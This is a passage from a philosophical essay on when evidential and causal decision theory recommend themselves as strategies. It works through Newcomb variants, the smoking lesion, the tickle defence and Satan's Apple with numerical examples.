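If the act is neither a cause of the state nor evidence about it, both results reduce to the one Pettigrew and colleagues prove for Savage's theory.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A theory may still recommend itself when one of them fails, because the failure may be too small to change the ranking or may affect all strategies alike.

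### What happens when a condition fails

Ben's friends sometimes ask him for loans. He loses 1 unit of utility if he lends, 2 if he refuses (because he finds it so awkward), and nothing if nobody asks. His friends will learn how he responds, so his chance of being asked this month is 0.9 if he becomes a reliable lender and 0.2 if he becomes a reliable refuser. EDT and CDT both recommend lending when a friend asks. But the strategy of lending has an expected utility of −0.9 and the strategy of refusing has −0.4, so both theories recommend in advance that he become a refuser, and the problem condition fails for both.

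Now suppose Ben keeps his policy to himself, and the chances of being asked differ only because generous people tend to have made needy friends years ago. Adopting the lending strategy is still evidence that someone will ask, so EDT still ranks refusing higher. But adopting it doesn't cause anyone to ask, so CDT's version of the condition holds, and CDT recommends lending both in advance and on the day.

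The state condition can also fail for EDT alone. A coin toss will decide whether Dana gets an invitation to swim in a freezing lake. Swimming would lower her utility by 1, and a healthy heart adds 10 whether or not she swims. Swimming doesn't affect her heart, but people who would accept are slightly more likely to have a healthy one. Her credence that her heart is healthy is 0.58 given that she would accept and 0.50 given that she would decline.

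If the invitation comes, EDT assigns 5.8 − 1 = 4.8 to accepting and 5.0 to declining, so it recommends declining. But in advance it assigns 5.8 − 0.5 = 5.3 to the strategy of accepting and 5.0 to the strategy of declining, so it recommends the strategy of accepting. Good news about her heart is worth 0.8 to her. Swimming lowers her utility by 1, but in advance the expected loss is only 0.5, because half the time she will get the news without having to swim. When no invitation comes, she stays at home whatever her strategy is, so her strategy is evidence about her heart but her act is not. CDT ignores the news and recommends declining both in advance and when the invitation comes.

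Everitt, Leike and Hutter found the same split when they extended the two theories to agents who act repeatedly (*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, 2015). An evidential agent can condition on its next act alone or on its whole future policy, and the two versions sometimes recommend different acts. In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it before a stage where the agent might meet a kitten. The agent that conditions on its next act pays the doctor. The agent that conditions on its whole policy doesn't pay, because its policy is not to pet a kitten and it treats this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite.

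Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT has no such split. Intervening on the whole policy gives the agent the same beliefs about what it will observe next as intervening on the next act. This fits the CDT result above, but it depends on their model, in which the hidden state comes before all the acts and the agent cannot alter it. If someone can read the policy and respond to it, the choice of policy has effects beyond those of the acts themselves.

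Failures of the payoff condition tend to affect both theories. Farah has credence 0.01 that her neighbour's house will catch fire with the neighbour inside. Going in would have utility −50 for her and running away would have utility −30, so EDT and CDT both recommend running. But she would be ashamed to be someone who would run, and the shame has utility −1 even if there is never a fire. Being someone who would go in scores −0.5, and being someone who would run scores −0.3 − 0.99 = −1.29. Pettigrew and colleagues score strategies in a way that excludes such cases by definition.

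The payoff condition also fails when an agent makes several choices and her payoff depends on the combination. In Newcomb Insurance, a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you first choose one box or two and then bet on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. Schwarz discusses the case in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* and in an earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. CDT rejects every plan that includes betting that the forecast was accurate, because for each one another plan pays $50 more whatever the forecast was. Yet when the time comes to bet, CDT recommends betting that the forecast was accurate if you made a definite choice of boxes. This conflict can't be explained by a change in your desires or a failure to update your credences properly, since neither has occurred.

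The credence condition is the easiest to overlook. Hugo is deciding tonight which of two queues to join tomorrow, and he cares only about avoiding the one his twin joins. He has credence 0.7 that his twin will go left, so CDT favours a plan to go right. But the twins think alike, so once Hugo has settled on going right, he becomes 90 per cent confident that his twin has too, and CDT now recommends going left. His plan influenced only his own choice, but adopting it gave him evidence that changed his credence about his twin's.

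Hugo made no mistake in updating. He conditionalized on something he learned, so he satisfies Meacham's restrictions on the test. The credence condition is stricter, because under it the agent may update only on which problem she faces. Counting Hugo's knowledge of his plan as part of tomorrow's problem would satisfy the credence condition, but the problem condition would fail instead, because his choice of plan would determine which problem he faces.

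Schwarz considers a different repair, which is to judge each plan by the credences the agent would have on learning that she had adopted it. He proves that if a plan is best by those credences, the rest of it is still best by them after she has carried out its first steps. Each single act in the plan is also best, given two further assumptions. One is that she is always sure what she would go on to do after a given act. The other is that if she is certain she will carry out the plan, she is also certain that taking the next step would lead to the rest. But there may be no plan that is best by this standard. Hugo has none unless he can toss a coin that his twin's choice doesn't track.

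### How and when the agent adopts the rule

An agent can adopt a strategy by instructing a stockbroker, nominating a proxy, or tying herself to the mast as Ulysses did. If all four conditions hold, her choice of method makes no difference to the verdict. Otherwise it can change the verdict, because the problem and state conditions are about the event of adopting a strategy, and each method is a different event.

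Suppose Ben leaves his assistant a sealed note with instructions to grant any loan a friend requests. Nobody else knows about the note, so it can't lead to more requests, and CDT recommends the same policy in advance as it would when a friend asks. If he makes lending a habit, his friends will notice and ask for more loans, so CDT recommends against the habit.

EDT's evaluation of a strategy depends on what adopting it in a particular way reveals. Dana might tell a friend to throw her into the lake if the invitation comes. Giving that instruction takes less hardiness than walking into the water, so suppose it raises her credence in a healthy heart only to 0.52. The strategy now scores 5.2 − 0.5 = 4.7, which is less than the 5.0 for declining. EDT therefore doesn't recommend arranging to be thrown in, although it did recommend becoming someone who would walk in. This time its recommendation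 in advance agrees with its recommendation on the day.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents such cases in diagrams with one node for the agent's decision and another for the rule that produces it, with arrows from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the payoff through the decision and, separately, through the prediction. CDT evaluates an act by intervening on the decision, which cuts its link to the rule, so the prediction stays as it was. An intervention on the rule changes the prediction too. In these terms, CDT's state condition requires that the rule affect the payoff only through the decision.

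"Changing the rule" can also be ambiguous. In a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents running identical source code, it could mean changing what the code compiles to in one agent, which leaves the other as it was, or changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues associate CDT with the first reading, on which adopting a new rule has no influence on the twin. But if both agents load their code from the same file, someone who edits the file before they start influences both, even in the ordinary physical sense.

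Timing matters for CDT because causes come before their effects. Everitt and colleagues add a contract to Newcomb's problem. For $300,000, the agent can commit to paying a $2,000 penalty if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 but costs her $2,000, so CDT recommends taking one, and a reliable predictor will foresee this and put the million in the box. An agent who follows CDT therefore signs if the predictor hasn't made the forecast yet, and ends up with about $700,000 instead of about $1,000. She doesn't sign if the predictor has already made the forecast. An agent who follows EDT never signs, because she would take one box anyway.

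The same goes for giving up CDT altogether. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that according to CDT, an agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure should stop using CDT for future dilemmas of this kind but keep using it for any already under way. So whether CDT recommends itself can change over time, even if the agent's beliefs about how such problems work stay the same.

Pettigrew and colleagues make a similar point about a pill that turns you into a one-boxer. They say CDT recommends paying for the pill before the prediction because taking it causes you to face a better decision problem. They suggest that a conflict between a theory's two pieces of advice is objectionable only if choosing a strategy has no causal or evidential effect on which problems you face or on the value of your options. This is close to requiring the problem and state conditions. Strictly, though,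 the pill improves the state and doesn't change the problem, because you can't see into the box. If you could see the money before choosing, the pill would affect which problem you face.

Meacham gives an extreme case of timing, in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Nothing she does can influence the forecast, so CDT ranks the strategy of taking both boxes highest however early in life she considers it. Adopting that strategy will make her more confident that the opaque box is empty, which violates the credence condition, but this doesn't change the result because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever her credence is. So CDT recommends itself here, even though people who follow it can expect to get only $1,000. Meacham uses the case to argue that causal decision theorists can end up poor even if they can bind themselves.

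Meacham also distinguishes two senses of binding. In one, the agent has an extra act available now that leads straight to the outcome a strategy would have produced. In the other, she has enough willpower to carry out any plan she makes. Willpower doesn't help a committed follower of CDT carry out a plan that CDT will reject, because carrying it out would mean no longer following CDT. An extra act does help. If Hugo can buy a non-refundable ticket tonight for the right-hand queue, it won't matter that he will prefer the other queue tomorrow.

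### Agents who don't know their own credences

So far the agent has known what her credences are. Few people know theirs exactly, and Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, show that this causes trouble even if acts and states are independent. In their example, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each equally likely. Her credences in the four possibilities depend on which it is:

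| | Rain, and her credence is 0.6 | Rain, and her credence is 0.4 | Dry, and her credence is 0.6 | Dry, and her credence is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If her credence in rain is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If her credence in rain is 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone offers her two bets at 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if both it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. The second pays $1 if both it stays dry and her credence in rain is 0.6. If her credence is 0.6, she has credence 0.3 that the first bet will win and 0.2 that the second will, so she buys only the first, which can't win because her credence isn't 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys only the second, which can't win either. She loses 25 cents whatever happens.

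So Savage's theory can undermine itself too. Jane can work out that maximising expected utility with whatever credences she has will cost her 25 cents, and that she would lose nothing by turning down both bets. The proof that Savage's theory recommends itself doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each strategy picks a definite act in each problem. Maximising expected utility with whatever credences she has picks different acts depending on a fact that Jane doesn't know.

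Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of EDT and CDT, which use the agent's credences conditional on her actual credences, utilities and available acts, even if she doesn't know what those are. A self-confident Jane buys only the bet that can win given her actual credence. This policy has an expected gain of 25 cents by either of the credence functions she might have. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest programming a robot this way if its builder can't make it certain of its own credences. The obvious objection is that an agent can't consciously follow a rule that depends on facts she doesn't know. They reply that ordinary expected utility theory has the same defect, since it also requires her to act on credences she may be unsure of.

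The argument that an expected utility maximiser should prefer the self-confident version relies on Good's theorem about free information, which assumes that acts and states are independent. Its proponents concede that without this assumption, EDT and CDT may rank the self-confident version lower. They argue that the fault would then lie with EDT or CDT, because credences conditional on a truth are at least as accurate in expectation as the original ones. But this judges the two theories by the accuracy of the credences they use rather than by their own standard.

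## Where evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself

EDT passes the test in Newcomb's problem with a closed box. It favours taking one box both as an act and as a strategy, because the agent's strategy is as good a sign of the forecast as her act. This holds even if the predictor made the forecast before she was born, since EDT requires only that her strategy be evidence of the forecast.

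The trouble starts when she can find out what the predictor did before she chooses.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a variant by Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the first box or leaves it empty as before, but the agent sees the contents before she chooses. Her act then gives her no further evidence about them, so EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever she sees.

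Before she sees the boxes, she has four strategies to compare. One is to take both boxes if the million is there and only the empty box if it isn't, which would make every forecast false. Meacham stipulates that people with this disposition aren't allowed to play. The reverse strategy would make either forecast come true, and he assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time about people who ignore what they see, the scores are:

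| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Evidential expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 11,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 1,000 |

EDT is self-undermining here because it ranks the middle row, the only strategy that follows its advice, far below the top row.

The case violates the problem condition. What the agent sees fixes the payoffs open to her, so "full" and "empty" are two different decision problems, and her strategy is strong evidence about which one she will face. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more in each problem. But her credence that she will face "full" is 0.99 if she is a one-boxer and 0.01 if she takes both, a difference worth 980,000 in expected payoff.

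Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, explains how an agent can come to disagree with herself like this just by learning something. In his example, Mary faces a Newcomb's problem with $10 or nothing in box A, $1 in box B, and a predictor who is 90 per cent reliable. While the boxes are closed, EDT assigns an expected value of $9 to taking A alone and $2 to taking both. Once she sees the contents, taking both is worth $1 more, whatever she sees. She therefore knows in advance that her later self will reverse her preference.

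The reversal comes from a change of weights. With the boxes closed, Mary weighs the possible contents by her credence in them given each act, which is 0.9 for the $10 if she takes A alone. But when she asks what she expects to think after looking, she weighs them by her credence in seeing them, which is the same for both acts. If she is undecided, and so has credence 0.5 in seeing the $10, she expects to value A alone at 5 and both boxes at 6. Arntzenius regards such foreseeable reversals as a fault in EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that they can lead an evidential agent to pay not to see the contents.

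Arntzenius rejects leaving the $1 behind when Mary can see the $10. He calls people who do so insane, and says that their wealth is no evidence of their rationality. That is a reasonable answer to someone who compares the bank balances of one-boxers and two-boxers. It doesn't answer the charge that EDT undermines itself, because an agent who applies EDT before looking ranks the "insane" strategy first.

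### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius's other case is a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. Mary knows that the Yankees win 90 per cent of the time. Before each game she must back one of the teams, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Back the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

Just before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose the bet.

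If she hears that she will win, backing the Yankees will bring her $1 and backing the Red Sox $2, so EDT recommends the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, backing the Yankees will cost her $2 and backing the Red Sox only $1, so EDT recommends the Red Sox again. She therefore backs the Red Sox in every game.

Now score that strategy before any announcement:

V(always back the Red Sox) = (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 2) = −0.7

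V(always back the Yankees) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −2) = 0.7

Over ten games, Mary expects to lose $7 by following EDT and to gain $7 by always betting on the Yankees. These are the only two strategies consistent with the predictor always being right. If her choice of team depended on the announcement, then in some games every possible announcement would be false.

The problem condition fails again, because she faces a different decision problem after hearing "you will win" than after hearing "you will lose". Someone who always bets on the Yankees hears "you will win" 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for someone who always bets on the Red Sox. Betting on the Red Sox is better by $1 after either announcement, but always betting on them makes "you will lose" much more likely.

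In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses other choices that follow a prophecy and warns against confusing "this will happen" with "this will happen whatever I do". The distinction applies to Mary's losses. When she hears that she will lose, she treats the loss as settled and backs the Red Sox because that bet loses less money. But the announcement is true only because she backs the Red Sox and the Yankees are about to win. She would have won $1 by backing the Yankees.

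Arntzenius used the case to answer the one-boxers' taunt against CDT, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He argued that followers of CDT end up richer in this case, because they ignore the announcements and back the Yankees. He assumes that they have no credences about their own next bet. Ahmed and Price (2011) reply in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that he averages the returns over the wrong population of acts, and that the example is subtly incoherent.

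The complaint about averages has some force against Arntzenius's use of the case. By the time Mary bets, she has heard an announcement. Among the bets announced as winners, those on the Red Sox pay more, and among the bets announced as losers, those on the Red Sox lose less. Backing the Yankees looks better only when we pool the two groups, and Mary knows which group her bet belongs to. But someone choosing a strategy hasn't heard an announcement yet, so EDT's own formula pools the two groups. The complaint therefore doesn't remove the conflict between what EDT recommends in advance and on the day.

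If the charge of incoherence is right, evidential decision theory doesn't fail here, since a theory can't fail in a situation that makes no sense. Ahmed and Price base the charge on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on whether we could ever reasonably act for the sake of something in the past. *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) discusses an example in which Dummett imagines discovering that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He thinks that it would then be rational to keep saying it. But if he could read the letter first and found a bill, he could say "Click!" anyway and break the regularity. Mary is in a similar position. Whichever announcement she hears, and whichever team is going to win, one of her two bets would make the announcement false. It is hard to see how she can believe both that she is free to place either bet and that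 the announcement is infallible.

Suppose the announcement is right 99 per cent of the time instead of always, whichever team Mary backs and whichever team wins. If she hears that she will win, EDT assigns about 1.75 to backing the Red Sox and 1.00 to backing the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, the values are about −1.00 and −1.75. She still backs the Red Sox every time, and that strategy still scores −0.7. So EDT's failure doesn't seem to depend on a perfect predictor, though a defender could still doubt that Mary should expect 99 per cent accuracy about a choice she makes after hearing the announcement.

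### A predictor who reads the whole strategy

Both cases so far depend on the agent learning something that is connected with her own future choice. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game without this feature, in which a fair coin decides which problem she faces. She sees how the coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin hears her and guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are:

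| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost infallibly, what she would say in each case. If she would say the same thing in both cases, the demon learns nothing about the coin from her answer and guesses at random. It also guesses at random if she gives an answer it did not expect.

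If the coin lands heads, every theory recommends saying "Up". If it lands tails, saying "Up" is evidence that the demon predicted "Up" in both cases and will guess at random, which gives her an average of 34. Saying "Down" is evidence that the demon predicted "Down" and will correctly infer tails, which gives her 44. So EDT recommends "Down". But then the demon can also infer heads whenever she says "Up", so she gets only 40 when the coin lands heads, and her overall average is 42.

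If she says "Up" both times, she gets 34 on average from tails and 220 from heads, so the strategy scores 127. An agent who applies EDT before the coin lands therefore prefers a strategy that EDT will recommend abandoning if the coin lands tails.

This time the problem condition holds and the state condition fails. Both strategies have her say "Up" on heads, but that act is worth 40 in one strategy and 220 in the other, because the demon's guess depends on what she would have said on tails. When the coin does land tails, her calculation leaves out the 400 that makes the difference. Weatherson notes that if we replace the 400 with a number below 60, EDT's strategy has the higher average and EDT recommends itself.

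Ian Wells gave an earlier case of this kind. Ahmed objected that followers of EDT and CDT enter it with different evidence about their own later choices, so comparing their winnings is unfair. Weatherson designed his game to avoid this objection. The objection does not apply to the test for self-recommendation anyway, because that test compares strategies from the point of view of one agent with one body of evidence.

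### The smoking lesion, with the choice fixed in advance

No predictor is needed to break the state condition. The following variant of the smoking lesion is new, rather than taken from the literature. Smoking is worth 10 to Iris and cancer would cost her 100. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. The lesion also gives people an impulse to smoke when there are cigarettes within reach. Iris will be at a party where someone will offer her cigarettes. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes there and 0.2 given that she abstains. If she decides at the party, EDT gives:

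V(smoke) = 10 − (0.8 × 100) = −70

V(abstain) = −(0.2 × 100) = −20

So EDT recommends abstaining. But suppose that Iris can settle the matter a week earlier, by telling the host either to make sure that she smokes or to keep the cigarettes away from her. There are no cigarettes within reach when she gives the instruction, and the lesion has no effect on which instruction people give. If her credence in the lesion is 0.5, it stays at 0.5 whichever she chooses:

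V(arrange to smoke) = 10 − (0.5 × 100) = −40

V(arrange to abstain) = −(0.5 × 100) = −50

EDT now recommends arranging to smoke. The advantage is 10 whatever her credence in the lesion, because the instruction doesn't change that credence. So EDT recommends in advance against the strategy it would recommend at the party.

In Weatherson's game, the strategy provided evidence that the act did not provide. The reverse holds for Iris, because smoking at the party would be bad news about her health, but arranging to smoke is not evidence about it. The state condition requires the strategy and the act to be equally good evidence about the state, so it fails in both cases.

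An evidentialist might object that choosing the strategy is itself a symptom of the lesion, which perhaps influences what people plan as well as what they do at parties. If it influences both equally, the scores of the two arrangements become −70 and −20, and EDT recommends abstaining at both times, so the conflict disappears.

A weaker influence may also be enough. Let g be how much higher her credence in the lesion is given that she arranges to smoke than given that she arranges to abstain. Arranging to smoke then scores 10 − 100g more than arranging to abstain, so EDT recommends it only if g is below 0.1. The corresponding difference for the act itself, at the party, is 0.6. The objection therefore succeeds if the instruction is at least one sixth as strong a symptom as the act.

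Whether choosing in advance is a symptom of the lesion depends on how the lesion works. If it shapes a person's tastes over many years, it probably affects her plans too. If it works through an impulse that only the sight of a cigarette sets off, we have no reason to expect it to affect instructions she gave a week before. An evidentialist who insists that every way of choosing in advance must be a symptom would need an argument that also covers lesions of the second kind.

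### The tickle defence

A more popular reply, the tickle defence, is that the act is not a symptom. If Iris notices the impulse before she decides, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. If t is her credence in the lesion after noticing how she feels, EDT assigns 10 − 100t to smoking and −100t to abstaining. It therefore recommends smoking both in advance and at the party, and so passes the test.

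The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised this argument. An agent may not feel any literal tickle, but in his view a common cause can affect a rational agent's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Let C be the common cause, A the act and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Eells's followers call a *metatickle*. Once we take T into account, C makes no further difference to whether she performs the act:

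P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

If the agent is certain of T, she can leave it out of the formula, and A is then probabilistically independent of C. Independence runs in both directions, so learning that she performs A tells her nothing about C. It also tells her nothing about the state S that C produces:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

The defence requires Iris to know her own mind well, though not perfectly. It works if self-knowledge reduces the difference that smoking makes to her credence that she has the lesion from 0.6 to less than 0.1. It doesn't work if she misreads her impulses, or if the lesion moves her hand towards the packet without first affecting what she wants.

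It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that choosing a strategy is a symptom. According to Khan, Eells held that the common cause doesn't work by changing the agent's decision rule, because whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, has an overwhelming influence on it. If he is right, adopting a rule is not a symptom of the lesion. If the lesion instead affects her choice of strategy through her desires, an agent who knows her desires can discount that evidence in advance, just as she can at the party.

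It is also hard to explain how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires, since they may change while she deliberates. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes a model by Skyrms in which the evidence that her act provides shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, an undecided agent starts with a strong reason to take one box, so she leans that way. But when she is nearly certain of taking one box, her credence that the million is there is less than 0.001 higher conditional on taking one box than on taking both. The extra $1,000 then outweighs this difference, so EDT favors taking both and she becomes less certain of taking one. She ends up stuck, still uncertain what she will do.

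Huttegger drops one of the assumptions behind this result and finds plausible models in which the evidential agent ends up taking both boxes. On his account, EDT and CDT still conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective, so she may not do what she decides. Khan applies the same approach to problems in which each option looks worse once the agent leans towards it, and shows that reconciling the theories in these cases requires further, questionable assumptions.

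The tickle defence stops EDT from undermining itself over the lesion, but extending it to Newcomb's problem creates a difficulty that discussions of the lesion don't bring out. Suppose the metatickle leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes on the day. Now let the agent choose her strategy before the predictor makes the forecast, and let the forecast depend on that strategy. Knowing her present beliefs and desires can't cancel the evidence her choice provides, because the strategy helps to cause the forecast. EDT therefore still ranks the strategy of taking one box far above the strategy of taking both, so it no longer recommends itself in Newcomb's problem, which had been its most impressive success.

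### Where EDT passes

EDT recommends itself whenever its versions of the four conditions hold. They hold in many cases where acts are strong evidence about the state, such as Newcomb's problem with a closed box and a forecast that doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other problems. A prisoner whose partner thinks as she does can follow EDT and stay silent, and can endorse that choice in advance, provided she chooses without first learning what her partner did. EDT also recommends itself in Iris's case if her plans are as much a symptom as her acts, or if she knows herself well enough that neither is a symptom.

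EDT can also pass when one of the conditions fails, if the failure is small. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box scores higher than always taking both only if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as in the closed version. If the predictor is no more accurate than that, an evidential agent who sees the boxes first has no reason to wish that she were a one-boxer.

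Even a nearly perfect predictor causes no conflict if the agent has always known what is in the boxes. Meacham considers an agent whose first credences include this information, so there is no earlier time when she expects one-boxing to make her rich. EDT always recommends that she take both boxes, and if the first box is empty, she gets $1,000 without ever having preferred another strategy.

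## Where causal decision theory fails to recommend itself

CDT succeeds in several of the cases where EDT fails. It recommends smoking to Iris both at the party and a week before, because it never treats her choice as evidence about the lesion. But adopting a strategy can have effects as well as provide evidence. Under CDT, those effects matter while they are in the future but not once they are past, so its recommendation can change over time.

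### Newcomb's problem before and after the forecast

CDT recommends itself if the predictor has already made the forecast when the agent adopts a strategy, as it did when the forecast came before her birth. Taking both boxes then scores 1,000 more than taking one, whether it is evaluated as a strategy or as an act.

Now suppose she adopts a strategy on Monday, the predictor examines her on Tuesday, and she chooses on Wednesday. Her choice of strategy helps cause the forecast. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, CDT therefore scores the one-boxing strategy at 990,000 and the two-boxing strategy at 11,000, as EDT does.

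By Wednesday she can no longer influence the forecast, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. The only strategy that follows this advice is the one CDT valued 979,000 lower on Monday, so CDT is self-undermining. The state condition fails because the strategy affects what is in the box, but the act it picks does not.

This is why CDT recommends the one-boxing pill that Pettigrew and colleagues mention. On Monday the pill is worth any price below $979,000. By Wednesday its only effect is to make her leave $1,000 behind, so CDT would recommend paying up to $1,000 for an antidote. If she already has an antidote, and still follows CDT in everything except the choice of boxes, a good predictor will foresee that she will take the antidote and will leave the box empty. The pill is therefore worth buying only if she can't undo its effect.

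Causal decision theorists have long had an answer to the objection that their followers end up poor. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, say that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. The philosopher James Joyce adds that two-boxers make the best of their situation, which includes whatever the predictor has already put in the box. This is a consistent defence of taking both boxes on Wednesday, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because on Monday CDT's own formula favours becoming a one-boxer.

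Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, think a causal decision theorist can easily explain that the advice changes because she loses her influence over the box. They add that an evidentialist would be hypocritical to complain, since EDT changes its advice in a similar way when the boxes are transparent.

### How much influence is enough

An agent may not know whether the predictor has examined her yet. Let p be her credence that the examination is still to come. The one-boxing strategy gains 979,000 if it is and loses 1,000 if it isn't, so CDT prefers that strategy whenever:

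979,000 × p > 1,000 × (1 − p)

With these payoffs, this holds if p is above about 0.001, so CDT recommends itself only if she is at least about 99.9 per cent sure that the predictor has finished.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches the same threshold in a different way. He imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to use a single decision theory, perhaps through education. He measures a theory's performance by E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if everyone used theory d.

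He then assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to compare, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform. The second assumption would fail if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT or any other theory that leads everyone to perform the same act. If a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends, its score is the average utility that would result if everyone performed that act. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, recommends the act for which that average is highest.

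So CDT maximises the quantity being measured. An evidentialist needn't accept the measure, since it counts only the effects of imposing a theory on people. For CDT, however, the measure is close to the test of self-recommendation, and the second assumption plays much the same role as the state and payoff conditions.

Sjölander's *personal decision theory* (PDT) does even better by this measure. According to PDT, each agent should maximise the utility her act would bring her personally, rather than the average for the population. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would have utility 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the reverse is true of everyone else. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, whereas if everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits her and the average is 1. Sjölander proves that, under his assumptions, no theory does better than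 PDT.

But under PDT, assuming that beliefs are correct means assuming that each person knows exactly what each act would bring her. An agent who follows Lewis's version of CDT already uses her own credences about the effects of her acts, and with the same knowledge she would make the same choices. PDT's advantage seems to come from the extra information.

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail, because the predictor may pick up signs of how the agent reasons. CDT and PDT both recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Suppose that using CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by Δ. Using CDT then gains each person $1,000 and costs her Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies only on things that the theory doesn't affect, such as age, Δ is zero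 and people who use CDT end up $1,000 better off. If the forecast depends entirely on the theory, people who use EDT end up $999,000 better off. For the agent who is unsure about the timing, Δ is 0.98 × p, so the two thresholds agree.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces one by one, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. She suffers no penalty for taking a finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. In the version Meacham uses, the whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, each piece is worth its fraction of the apple, and expulsion is worth −10.

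Suppose that Eve can't bind herself, and that she is sure her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the others. Satan offers her the first piece. If she takes infinitely many of the others, God will expel her whether or not she takes this one. If she takes only finitely many others, she will stay in Eden either way. In both cases she is 1/2 better off with the piece, so CDT recommends taking it. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, which is worth 1/4, and to every piece after that. Eve takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by declining everything.

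Before the first offer, CDT gives the strategy "take the first hundred pieces and no more" a score of just under 1. No strategy is best, because taking 101 pieces is better than taking 100. Meacham therefore lets a theory permit any option that scores close enough to the upper limit, which here is 1. CDT's own strategy falls short of that limit by 10, so CDT rules it out.

The case violates the payoff condition because whether God expels Eve depends on all her picks together. Each pick gains her a little apple, and these gains add up to 1, but no single pick determines whether she loses 10. So comparing taking a piece with declining it never includes that loss.

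All this requires infinitely many pieces. If Satan cut the apple into ten pieces and the penalty were for taking all ten, Eve would take nine and decline the tenth because it would get her expelled. It also requires her to decide piece by piece. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if she chose a whole set of pieces at once, the argument for taking each piece wouldn't show that she should take all of them. CDT would then permit her to take some large finite number.

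Resolving to stop might save her, but only if she were sure to keep the resolution. If she thinks there is even a one in ten million chance that she will take each later piece, and these chances are independent, she should be certain that she will take infinitely many.

EDT leads Eve to the same disaster if she also thinks that her choice about one piece is no evidence about her other choices. If she thinks it is evidence, EDT may recommend declining. By the tenth piece, the apple still on offer is worth less than 0.002. EDT would then recommend declining if taking the piece raised her credence that God will expel her by as little as 0.0002.

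Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, accept that Eve should take every piece if her choices don't influence each other. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising her on one piece. No adviser can keep her in Eden by telling her to refuse a piece, so each should tell her to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues think her trouble comes from her inability to bind herself.

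A later paper, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, places the case in a family of puzzles where value jumps at infinity. Eve's total approaches 1 as she takes more pieces, but it is −9 if she takes them all. The paper compares her position to having intransitive preferences, and notes that someone could pump her for money even though none of her preferences looks defective. Since the puzzle depends on infinity and can also arise for EDT, it is weak evidence against CDT in particular. Newcomb Insurance is a better example of how the payoff condition can fail, because it involves only two choices.

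### Death in Damascus

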